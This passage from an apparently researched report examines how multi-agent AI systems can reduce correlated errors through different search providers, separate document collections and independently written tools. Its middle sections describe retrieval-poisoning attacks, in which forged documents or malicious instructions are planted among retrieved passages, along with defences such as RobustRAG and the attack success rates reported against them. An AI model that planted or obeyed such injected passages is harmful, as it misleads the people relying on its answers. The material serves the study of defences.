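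The share of questions with a contradictory snippet differed little between providers, and chance could explain the gaps. The ratio of contradictory to supporting snippets varied more. For every snippet that supported the correct answer, Brave returned 0.9 that contradicted it, Tavily 1.9 and Firecrawl 2.6. These ratios have wide margins of error, but they suggest that an agent using Firecrawl had to find the correct answer among a higher proportion of contradictory snippets.

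Using different providers did not always prevent agents from making the same mistake. One question asked how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the American version of *The Voice* between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The answer is five, but the agents in all three runs answered nine, his lifetime total. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons, but the agent still gave the more prominent number, which other snippets nearby repeated.

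That may be a common problem. With each provider, the agent got more than 50 questions wrong even though the text of the correct answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved material. This is a loose test, since an answer such as "5" can appear on a page for unrelated reasons. Even so, some of these failures look more like reading errors than search errors, and switching providers would do little to fix those.

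The three runs found pages in different ways, but they all opened them through the same service, Jina Reader, which converts web pages into plain text. If Jina Reader dropped a table from a page, every run that opened that page would miss the table. The runs also shared a cache of the converted pages, so a later run could receive the same text an earlier run had read.

### What the overlap shows

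All three runs were right on 10 questions, exactly two on 12, exactly one on 22 and none on 56. At least one run was therefore right on 44 questions (the oracle union), 18 more than the best single provider. Selvam and Ghosh call this a ceiling reached with hindsight, since a real system would not know which run to believe.

The following calculations use the paper's counts but do not appear in it. If the three runs had failed independently, all three would have failed on 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 = 41.6% of questions, or about 42, but they all failed on 56. Each pair of runs had an error correlation of about 0.40, so a good deal of joint failure remained even with different providers.

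A strict two-of-three vote needs at least two correct answers, so it would have been right on 10 + 12 = 22 questions, fewer than any one of the providers alone. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse for voters who are right only a quarter of the time, so on questions this hard, taking a majority vote of three providers is less accurate than using one. Shared failures did not cause the poor result, since independent runs would have had at least two correct answers on only 16 questions.

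A judge could do better in principle, but on 22 of the 44 questions in the oracle union it would have to side with one agent against the other two. Letting the judge search as well would give it new evidence when the agents disagree. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a supervising agent identifies where ten forecasts disagree and looks for more evidence on those points. Its forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability, so lower is better) of 0.1125, compared with 0.1168 for a supervisor that only combined the forecasts. Picking one of the ten forecasts did poorly. The gain from searching is small, and forecasting is a different task from answering factual questions.

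Differences in question difficulty alone make failures coincide, so the 14 extra joint failures also don't prove that the providers share sources. Suppose 24 of the 100 questions are fairly easy, and each run has a 75% chance of getting each one right. The other 76 are hard, and the chance is 10%. Within each group, the runs succeed or fail independently.

| Runs with the right answer | Observed | Independent, all questions equally hard | Independent, 24 easy and 76 hard |
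|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| Exactly two | 12 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Exactly one | 22 | 42.4 | 21.8 |
| None | 56 | 41.6 | 55.8 |

The last column reproduces the observed counts almost exactly without any shared source, so the overlap table is not enough to distinguish shared sources from uneven difficulty. The close fit is not evidence that the questions divide as the example assumes, because the example has enough adjustable numbers to fit these counts. In the covariance identity from He and Yu, difficulty is another possible $Z$.

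The same example casts doubt on how much of the gain came from using different providers. If the variation within each group came from luck in the run rather than from the provider, three runs on Brave alone would also have had an oracle union of 44. Selvam and Ghosh did not rerun any provider as a control, so it is unclear how many of the 18 extra questions came from changing the provider and how many from trying again. Repeats on one provider might have been very similar, because the model ran at temperature zero and usually opened with the same query. But they might also have diverged, since small differences early in a search can grow and live search results change.

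The experiment is also small. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Firecrawl runs from 10 fewer correct answers to 8 more, so the nearly equal scores do not show that the providers are equally good.

### How much the providers' sources overlap

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 queries to each AI system it tested and counted how many of the system's sources also appeared in the first five pages of ordinary Google results.

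| System | Sources also in Google's first five pages |
|---|---|
| Tavily | 55% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 30% |
| Gensee | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overlap. Given these overlaps, an agent using Tavily and another using Google would often have the same pages available, while an agent using GPT-5's search would more often have different ones. The comparison is not quite even, because Jin and colleagues counted every page that Tavily and Gensee returned but only the pages that the language models cited.

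The more important limit for input diversification is that these figures measure each system's overlap with Google, not the systems' overlap with each other. Tavily and Perplexity might have most of the pages they share with Google in common, or hardly any. Different URLs also don't guarantee different information, since two sites can carry the same press release and two providers can draw on the same index.

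Jin and colleagues also scored the quality of the sources. GPT-5 scored highest and Tavily lowest. They conclude from this that good sources mostly lie outside simple keyword results. But low overlap with Google did not always go with better sources. Gemini 3 Pro overlapped little with Google and still scored below Claude, which overlapped much more.

The best provider can also depend on the model. Switching from Tavily to Gensee raised a DeepSeek chat model's source-quality score from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score from 75.8 to 74.1. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, though the second result was unfavorable to Gensee. A developer should test each provider with the model that will use it.

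In specialised fields, different search providers may lead agents to the same sources. Vals AI's *Vals Web Search Index* (2026) gave agents finance and legal tasks and changed only the search tool. In finance, the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supplied 54% of citations when models used their own companies' search tools, 58% with Exa and 77% with Keenable. In law, the free legal library Justia was the most cited site with all three. The agents may have cited different pages on these sites, and the official filing is the right place to look for a company's accounts. But if a filing contains an error, changing the search tool does little to stop agents from repeating it.

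A different tool can still find the evidence more reliably. Exa raised finance scores by 6.5 points over the companies' own search. The gain was largest in market analysis, and there was none in financial modelling. In law, Vals AI found no clear difference.

The gaps between providers were larger in the Search Index that Artificial Analysis launched in August 2026, which tested each provider with the same GPT-5.6 Luna agent. Scores ranged from 65 to 75, compared with 33 for the model without search. Brave scored 65, Tavily 66 and Firecrawl 73, although the three had tied in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment. Despite their similar totals, Tavily beat Brave by 74 to 62 on broad questions with lists of answers, and Brave beat Tavily by 67 to 59 on hard-to-find facts.

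That is some evidence that the two have complementary strengths, at least across types of task, but it does not show whether they fail on the same questions. Artificial Analysis holds the model, the page reader and the number of results fixed, which is ideal for measuring joint failure, but it publishes only averages. If it published every provider's results question by question, anyone could repeat the overlap calculation on 1,700 tasks instead of 100.

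By late November, average scores on the index ran from 68 to 86, so replacing a top-scoring provider with a bottom-scoring one for the sake of variety could easily lose more correct answers than it saves. In Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel, the weak judges' errors similarly outweighed the benefit of their independence.

### Forecasting bots that search several providers

The best-documented systems in regular use that query several providers are entries in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus ran a contest in spring 2026 in which 173 bots predicted real events. The winner, GreeneiBot2, searches through AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5 in parallel before it makes a forecast. From its developer's description, this design looks closer to pooling results than to giving each agent its own provider. Metaculus repeats the description but doesn't claim that the design explains the win.

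Bots that use more research providers tend to score higher. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the number of providers correlated with total score at 0.42 in the autumn 2025 tournament. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winners used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for non-winners.

This is weak evidence of causation. Only 39 developers answered the autumn survey, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, and 10 of them were non-winners. A developer who connects a second provider has probably improved the rest of the bot too. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which analyses the next survey, warns that that survey's sample is small and that many of the correlations are likely confounded.

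Metaculus also ran a more controlled comparison in the spring tournament, in which eleven of its own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Its *FutureEval Spring results* reports that their scores were close and that no provider was clearly better than another. If using more providers does help forecasters, the reason is probably not that a second provider is better than the first. It could help because the providers find different things, but testing that would require comparing the bots' errors question by question.

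## Assigning agents different document collections

A document collection is a body of text that a developer chooses and stores, such as a company's files, a copy of Wikipedia or an archive of medical papers. Agents usually read one through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever ranks the stored passages by how well they match the question, and the system adds the top few, often ten, to the language model's prompt before it answers. The developer knows what each collection holds and can decide which agent reads which, but can't be sure that different search providers have different indexes.

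### One forged letter, three arrangements

Suppose the purchasing department has three collections: a copy of the issuing body's register, its own correspondence with the supplier, and reports from factory inspectors. The register and the inspectors' reports both record that the issuing body has withdrawn the certificate. Someone then adds a forged letter to the correspondence. The letter says that the certificate has been renewed.

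In a pooled arrangement, the developer merges the collections and every agent searches all of them. The letter matches the question well, so all three agents retrieve it along with the genuine records. If each agent instead searches its own collection and the merging rule uses only their answers, only one agent retrieves the letter. In a third arrangement, the agents search separately, then share their answers and reasons and revise. Only one agent retrieves the letter here too, but the other two learn its claim from that agent.

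| Arrangement | Agents that read the letter | Agents that only hear its claim | Vote if every reader believes the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reading | 3 | 0 | 3–0 for the wrong answer |
| Separate reading, merged answers | 1 | 0 | 2–1 for the right answer |
| Separate reading, then exchange | 1 | 2 | Depends on whether the other two hold firm |

Separate reading makes things worse for the agent that gets the letter, because that agent has no register entry to contradict the letter. The arrangement works only because that agent has one vote. When all the agents read the same pool of documents, each could notice the conflict, but models often don't. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) put one false passage among ten and had three small open-weight models read all ten together. The models gave the attacker's answer to 38–40% of questions in Natural Questions, a set of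 ordinary search queries, and to 51–61% in HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Larger models may resist better. But if three agents run on one model and read the same ten passages, they will probably make most of these errors together.

Separate collections also limit what an attacker gains by planting many documents. Someone who can add letters to the correspondence could plant fifty forgeries, enough to fill all ten results of a search across the pooled collections. If each agent searches only its own collection, the forgeries reach only the agent assigned to the correspondence, so the attacker still controls only one of the three votes.

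Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested the exchange arrangement. Their system, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate agent. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, combines the agents' answers and explains its choice. The agents read this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. On FaithEval, a benchmark in which some documents contain subtle misinformation, Llama 3.3 70B was right 27.3% of the time when it read all the documents together. Using one agent per document without discussion raised this to 37.8%, and adding discussion raised it to 43.1%. Separate reading and the aggregator therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

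GPT-4o-mini scored 21.0% with pooled documents, which was worse than the 31.0% it scored with no documents. With MADAM-RAG, it scored 38.5%.

MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues added more documents supporting the same wrong answer, though it remained higher than with pooled reading. They report the accuracy of the final answer but not how often an agent with a true document abandoned that document's answer during the discussion, which would show how far a false claim spreads between agents.

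### Different documents when none is false

Varied documents can help even when all of them are accurate. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the models could not answer from memory. Without documents, the models were right 2–4% of the time. Each model then read up to five documents at once: exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or separately written documents from different genres (news, blogs, social media, corporate texts and encyclopedia articles).

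| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases brought no significant gain, except for three or four points in some tests of the smallest model. Five copies made the 3B model slightly worse. Documents from different genres helped every model, and each added document helped further. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 17% to 47%, which matches the relative gain of five genres over five copies. That gain is 11.9 to 24.7 percentage points.

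Every document in the study supported the right answer, and Ross and colleagues had checked that GPT-4o could work out the answer from each one alone. The experiment therefore measures comprehension and cannot show whether varied documents protect against a false source. In Bara's terms, the source error was zero and the extra documents reduced only the reading error. The study also had no separate agents and no vote, because a single model read all the documents together.

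Some of the gain may come from including an encyclopedia article rather than from variety. Models that read a single encyclopedia article were right 70–85% of the time, compared with 37–62% for a single social media document, and a set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia article. Gemma scored 82.4% with the encyclopedia article alone and 80.1% with all five genres, though the two sets of questions differed somewhat. Ross and colleagues did rule out the possibility that extra documents help only because one of them states the answer word for word. On 252 questions where none did, the 8B model's accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five. But this result doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having one clear document in the set.

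If a developer splits such a set so that each agent gets one genre, only one agent reads the encyclopedia article, and the other four, which have harder documents, can outvote it.

### A web searcher paired with a Wikipedia reader

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests giving different collections to two agents that debate whether a claim is true. One agent searches the web through Tavily, and the other searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles. Each retrieves three documents per query and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. In later rounds, each agent sees the other's previous answer, may rewrite its query and searches again.

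The debate ends early if the agents agree and both answers pass two automatic checks, one for whether the retrieved documents support the answer and one for whether it addresses the claim. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds.

Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets: FEVER and FEVEROUS, whose claims derive from Wikipedia, and FAVIQ and AVERITEC, whose claims come from real-world settings. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0%. An earlier debate system, MADKE, which retrieves its documents once before the debate, averaged 68.0%. MAD, another earlier system, has agents argue from memory and averaged 52.9%.

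Jeong and colleagues report that Tool-MAD's largest gains were 5.5% over MADKE and 35.5% over MAD. Both figures are percentage-point differences on FEVEROUS, and the second is 35.0 when calculated from the scores in the paper. With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest gains were 35.5 points over MADKE and 45.5 over MAD. Tool-MAD also beat both systems on two sets of medical questions, for which Jeong and colleagues substituted medical or scholarly sources.

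Tool-MAD differs from these systems in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from the gains how much different sources contribute. A further experiment isolated their effect by changing only the agents' tools and keeping the rest of the procedure the same, including the rewritten queries and the checks.

| Debating pair | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVERITEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
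| Web and web | 67.0% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| Wikipedia and web | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

The mixed pair beat the better same-tool pair by 5.5 to 11 points, with an average of 7.75. The two same-tool pairs scored almost identically, so the gain did not come simply from one tool being better than the other. This is some of the most direct evidence that different inputs help agents working on the same task.

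With 200 claims per dataset, chance could explain the individual gaps on FEVER and AVERITEC. Pooling all 800 claims gives a rough 95% interval of 3 to 12 points for the average gain.

Separate tests suggest that the other parts of the design matter less. Letting agents rewrite their queries added 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2.0 on FEVER, 1.0 on AVERITEC and nothing on FAVIQ. The automatic checks helped on every dataset, by at most 4.5 points.

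Jeong and colleagues report how often the final answer was right but not how often both agents were wrong, so it is unclear whether the mixed pair failed together less often or settled disagreements better. The two agents' documents may also have overlapped, since a web search can return Wikipedia pages, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

Document collections of different ages can disagree. In one example, the web agent found that the Fort Myers police chief had recently died, which made a claim about the police department false. The dataset still labelled the claim as true because its label was older. A more current source can therefore give a better answer and still lower the benchmark score.

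### Answering from each passage alone

Separate reading can also protect a system that has only one collection. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. It splits the retrieved passages into groups (one passage per group by default), has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

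For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to tally, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. One version of the system therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. A false passage can add only one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats its claim. The system then asks the model to answer again from the most common keywords, without the passages.

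The guarantee for voting comes from counting votes. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages, and the answers from the other nine split six to three for "withdrawn" over "valid". The false passage can raise "valid" to four votes at most, so "withdrawn" still wins. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the uncorrupted passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones. If the nine had split five to four, one false passage could force a tie, and the guarantee would not apply. The proof doesn't depend on what the false passage says, so it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works.

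Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on questions about recent news. When one passage in ten was corrupt, they could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 38% of short-answer questions. Pooled reading has no such guarantee. Isolating the passages did not reduce accuracy on the short-answer questions when there was no attack, with RobustRAG answering 71% correctly and pooled reading 69%. Across the short-answer tests, actual attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time against pooled reading and at most 15% against RobustRAG.

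All of this requires useful genuine passages to outnumber false ones. When Xiang and colleagues corrupted five of the ten passages, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. They argue that a small number of corrupt passages is a realistic assumption for web search, because an attacker would struggle to push many pages into the top results. That argument is weaker for a company archive that hundreds of employees can edit.

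The guarantee is also limited to deliberate corruption. If six of ten honest websites repeat the outdated directory entry, "valid" wins the vote even though no one attacked the system.

Later systems are designed to lose less information when they combine the answers. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model again answers from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The model then reads that set together.

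With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, this method scored 66.0% on Natural Questions, close to pooled reading's 66.6% and above RobustRAG's 60.4%. When Shen and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the top-ranked document, it scored 59.6%, compared with 57.6% for RobustRAG and 31.2% for pooled reading. Their main proof applies when at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker makes few errors. With a perfect checker, the limit on corrupt documents would rise to just under half.

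*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares many small combinations of passages and chooses one that is typical of the majority. It takes about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26–27 seconds for RobustRAG. However, more than half of the combinations must be free of false passages. Eight passages form 56 combinations of three. One false passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the condition fails even though six of the eight passages are genuine. The proof also limits only how far false passages can shift the numerical representation that the model receives, which does not guarantee a correct answer.

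Quan and colleagues' system, RAGSentinel, measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and removes the documents that differ most from the majority. In their main tests, where one document in ten was false, it kept the attacker's success rate to 11% or less. Their proof applies only when false documents are in the minority and this measure clearly distinguishes them from genuine ones.

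All of these methods favour the majority, even when it is wrong. If nine pages repeat the old directory entry and only the register records the withdrawal, the methods treat the register as the outlier. *GuardRAG* (2026) does the opposite and treats clusters of documents that seem coordinated as a warning sign. It works less well when there are only a few false documents, and it can mistake genuine documents that closely agree for an attack.

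Xiang and colleagues also suggest stopping false passages earlier, during retrieval, as *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) does. Giving agents separate collections is another early protection, because it limits how many agents one compromised archive can affect. A developer can combine this with isolated reading, which limits the influence of each passage within an archive.

### When no single collection holds the answer

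Giving agents different collections assumes that each agent can answer the question from its own documents. Suppose the department asks whether a valid certificate covers the pump it is about to buy. The register shows a valid certificate, but only for the supplier's Leeds factory. The shipping records show that the pumps have come from Porto since March. An agent with only the register says yes, and an agent with only the shipping records cannot tell. Merging their answers gives "yes", even though no document is false and neither agent has misread anything. An agent with both collections could work out that the answer is no.

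Quan and colleagues found a loss of this kind. With no attack, RobustRAG scored on average 8 points below pooled reading on Natural Questions and 18 points below on HotpotQA, where questions need several facts. Tan and colleagues did not find the same pattern. With one of their models, RobustRAG slightly beat pooled reading on HotpotQA, and with the other it fell further below pooled reading on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Xiang and colleagues designed and tested RobustRAG for questions that a single passage can answer.

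Exchange ought to solve the problem, since the agents could simply tell each other what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that they often don't. In one of their tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate: West City over a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill. All four know that the city and the town have good shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others lack:

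- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they tended to discuss what they all already knew and settle on an answer too soon. Larger groups did worse. Human groups had the same difficulty in three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

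Li and colleagues kept automatically generated tasks only if agents with partial information usually failed and agents with full information usually succeeded, so the results do not show how often real questions are this hard for agents with partial information. The agents also did not know that their information differed, whereas a developer who assigns the collections does, and can require each agent to list its relevant facts before any agent proposes an answer. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured communication protocol helped substantially, but *Consilience* (2026) describes existing multi-agent methods as only partial solutions when agents hold different evidence.

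Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and protecting each separately. For the pump, the system would ask several agents which factory makes it, and then ask several agents which factories the certificate covers. This provides a check only if more than one collection can answer each question, and the factory's name may appear only in the shipping records.

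## Using separately written tools and varied environments

Agents that read different documents can still fail together if they pass what they find to the same faulty program. Suppose three agents each find the correct inspection date for a certificate in a separate collection. The certificate lasts 24 months, so each agent uses the same date calculator to check whether it covers next week's delivery. If the calculator counts 24 months as 730 days, it sets the expiry date a day early whenever the period includes 29 February. All three agents could then wrongly reject a certificate on its last valid day.

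The remedy is to have several people or models write the calculator separately, an idea that comes from N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, which defines what the program must do, without consulting each other. The versions run on the same input, and a voter returns the output that most of them give. If there are only two versions and they disagree, neither has a majority, but the disagreement can trigger a safe response. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs diverged. On the Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

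### Where to hold the vote

A developer with three versions of a tool can give each agent its own version and let the agents vote on their final answers, or have every agent call all three versions and use the majority output. The table compares these options using the rates from the first certificate example, where each version is wrong on 5% of tasks and each of three agents independently errs on 10% of tasks even when its tool is right. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently.

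| Arrangement | Agents' vote fails |
|---|---|
| All agents call the same version | 7.7% |
| Each agent calls its own version | 5.7% |
| Each agent calls all three versions and uses the majority output | 3.5% |

Voting on the tool's output works best here because it corrects most tool errors before the agents add their own. If each agent has its own version, one agent can be wrong because of its tool and another because of its own mistake, and together they can outvote the third. The drawback of the shared vote is that if two versions have the same fault, every agent receives the wrong output. With one version each, the third agent would at least disagree.

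### The 1986 test of independence

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The specification described a simple anti-missile system that checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. It failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

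The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake. For example, four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required.

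*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Knight and Leveson found groups of three voting programs to be, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of the groups were less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Imagine drawing a program at random from all those that programmers might write to a specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that it fails on input $x$. Two programs drawn separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs $X$ that users supply gives

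$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The first term is the squared mean failure rate, which would be the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the date calculator receives two inputs equally often, an ordinary period and one that includes 29 February. One percent of possible programs fail on the ordinary period and 19% fail on the other, so the mean failure rate is 10%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1% of the time. They actually both fail (0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 1.81% of the time, and the extra 0.81 percentage points are the variance in failure rate between the inputs, 0.09². When one program fails, the input was probably the period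 with 29 February, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 10% to 18.1%.

The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In a worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of the inputs never cause any program to fail, and the mean failure rate is 0.58%. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

In the two-input example, a vote among three programs also fails more often than it would if the programs failed independently, 4.7% of the time rather than 2.8%. As in Anchan and Sen's analysis, voting makes failure more likely on an input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. If 60% of them fail on it, a vote among three fails 64.8% of the time.

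### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the developer require different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. If method A has difficulty $\theta_A$ and method B has difficulty $\theta_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big)$$

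A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all periods include a leap day. Programs written with method A fail on 1% of ordinary periods and 19% of those with a leap day, while programs written with method B fail on 19% of ordinary periods and 1% of the others. Each method still fails 10% of the time on average, but a program from A and a program from B fail together only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts.

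Such opposite weaknesses are hard to find. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. Even when the correlation is positive, using different methods can reduce joint failure as long as their difficult inputs do not fully coincide. But if the second method produces very unreliable programs, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs written with the better method.

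Making pairs of programs fail together less often does not guarantee a better majority vote. Suppose leap days, month ends and time-zone changes each affect a separate 1% of requests. One program fails on leap days and month ends, another on month ends and time zones, and the third on time zones and leap days. Each program fails on 2% of requests, and any two fail together on only 1%. But two of the three programs fail on every one of these requests, so the vote fails on 3%, more than any program alone. Littlewood and colleagues note that such cases exist for two-out-of-three systems, so a developer has to test the whole group and not only the pairs.

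### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Commissioning separate versions of a program used to be expensive, but coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. In this setting, the models write the tools. Any agent that later calls these programs receives different outputs if the programs differ, whichever model the agent runs on.

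Ron and colleagues used five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They paired the agents with a total of 23 models and had each pair write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts. Every attempt started from the original specification and 15 worked examples. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

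The 48 programs then ran on the same million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The gap was larger among the 17 programs written in Rust, which failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected.

The paper's counts imply that about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected under independence would be chance overlaps with one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 30, while the observed number would hardly change.

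### The wrong circle

Most of the shared failures came from a single geometry mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the shared failures were concentrated in two of them. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles differ only when the triangle has an obtuse angle, and they differ greatly when it is long and flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

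Programs in all three languages contained this mistake, as did programs from several coding agents. Using a different language, such as Rust instead of Python, does not correct a wrong formula.

Ron and colleagues conclude that most shared errors come from parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since the smallest enclosing circle is precisely defined. A smaller group of failures came from ambiguity. The specification didn't say whether to compare an angle directly or through the angle on the other side, and the two comparisons can give different results at limited precision. Programs from one Gemini model used a different comparison from the reference program. Four students had run into a similar precision problem with cosines 40 years earlier.

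### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and calculated how often each group's majority vote would fail. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The fall in the mean depends heavily on the worst program. That program failed 10,469 times, which, averaged over 48 programs, accounts for 218 of the single-program mean of 387, or 56%. The second row of the table excludes it from both sides of the comparison; this calculation is not in the paper.

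| Programs included | Mean failures, single program | Mean failures, vote of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 | 66% |
| 47, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 29% |

The failures that remain after voting come almost entirely from the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those programs fails on all 419, so the vote does no better than a single faulty program. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 groups, or 31%. Averaged over all groups, these inputs cause 131 failures per group, which equals the reported mean.

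Voting therefore protected well against a single bad program but poorly against a mistake that several programs shared. Protection against a single bad program matters, because the worst program had passed all 200 acceptance tests. A larger vote would also have corrected the circle mistake, because the correct programs outnumbered the faulty ones by 30 to 18. If more than half of the programs had made that mistake, adding programs would have made the vote less reliable.

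The same caution applies to the 1986 results. One student's program caused 51% of all the individual failures in that experiment, so the tenfold average improvement came partly from protection against that one outlier. Both experiments also used the same specification. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and they expect the exact counts to change if someone repeats the process.

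### Whether mixing models or languages helps

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three prompt styles, one of which asked for unconventional solutions, and collected five samples for each combination. They discarded the 41% of solutions that failed basic tests, much as an acceptance test would.

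Of the pairs of remaining programs that had failures, 66% failed together on ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of voting remained. They calculated each group's actual gain in reliability as a percentage of the gain it would have achieved if its members had failed independently.

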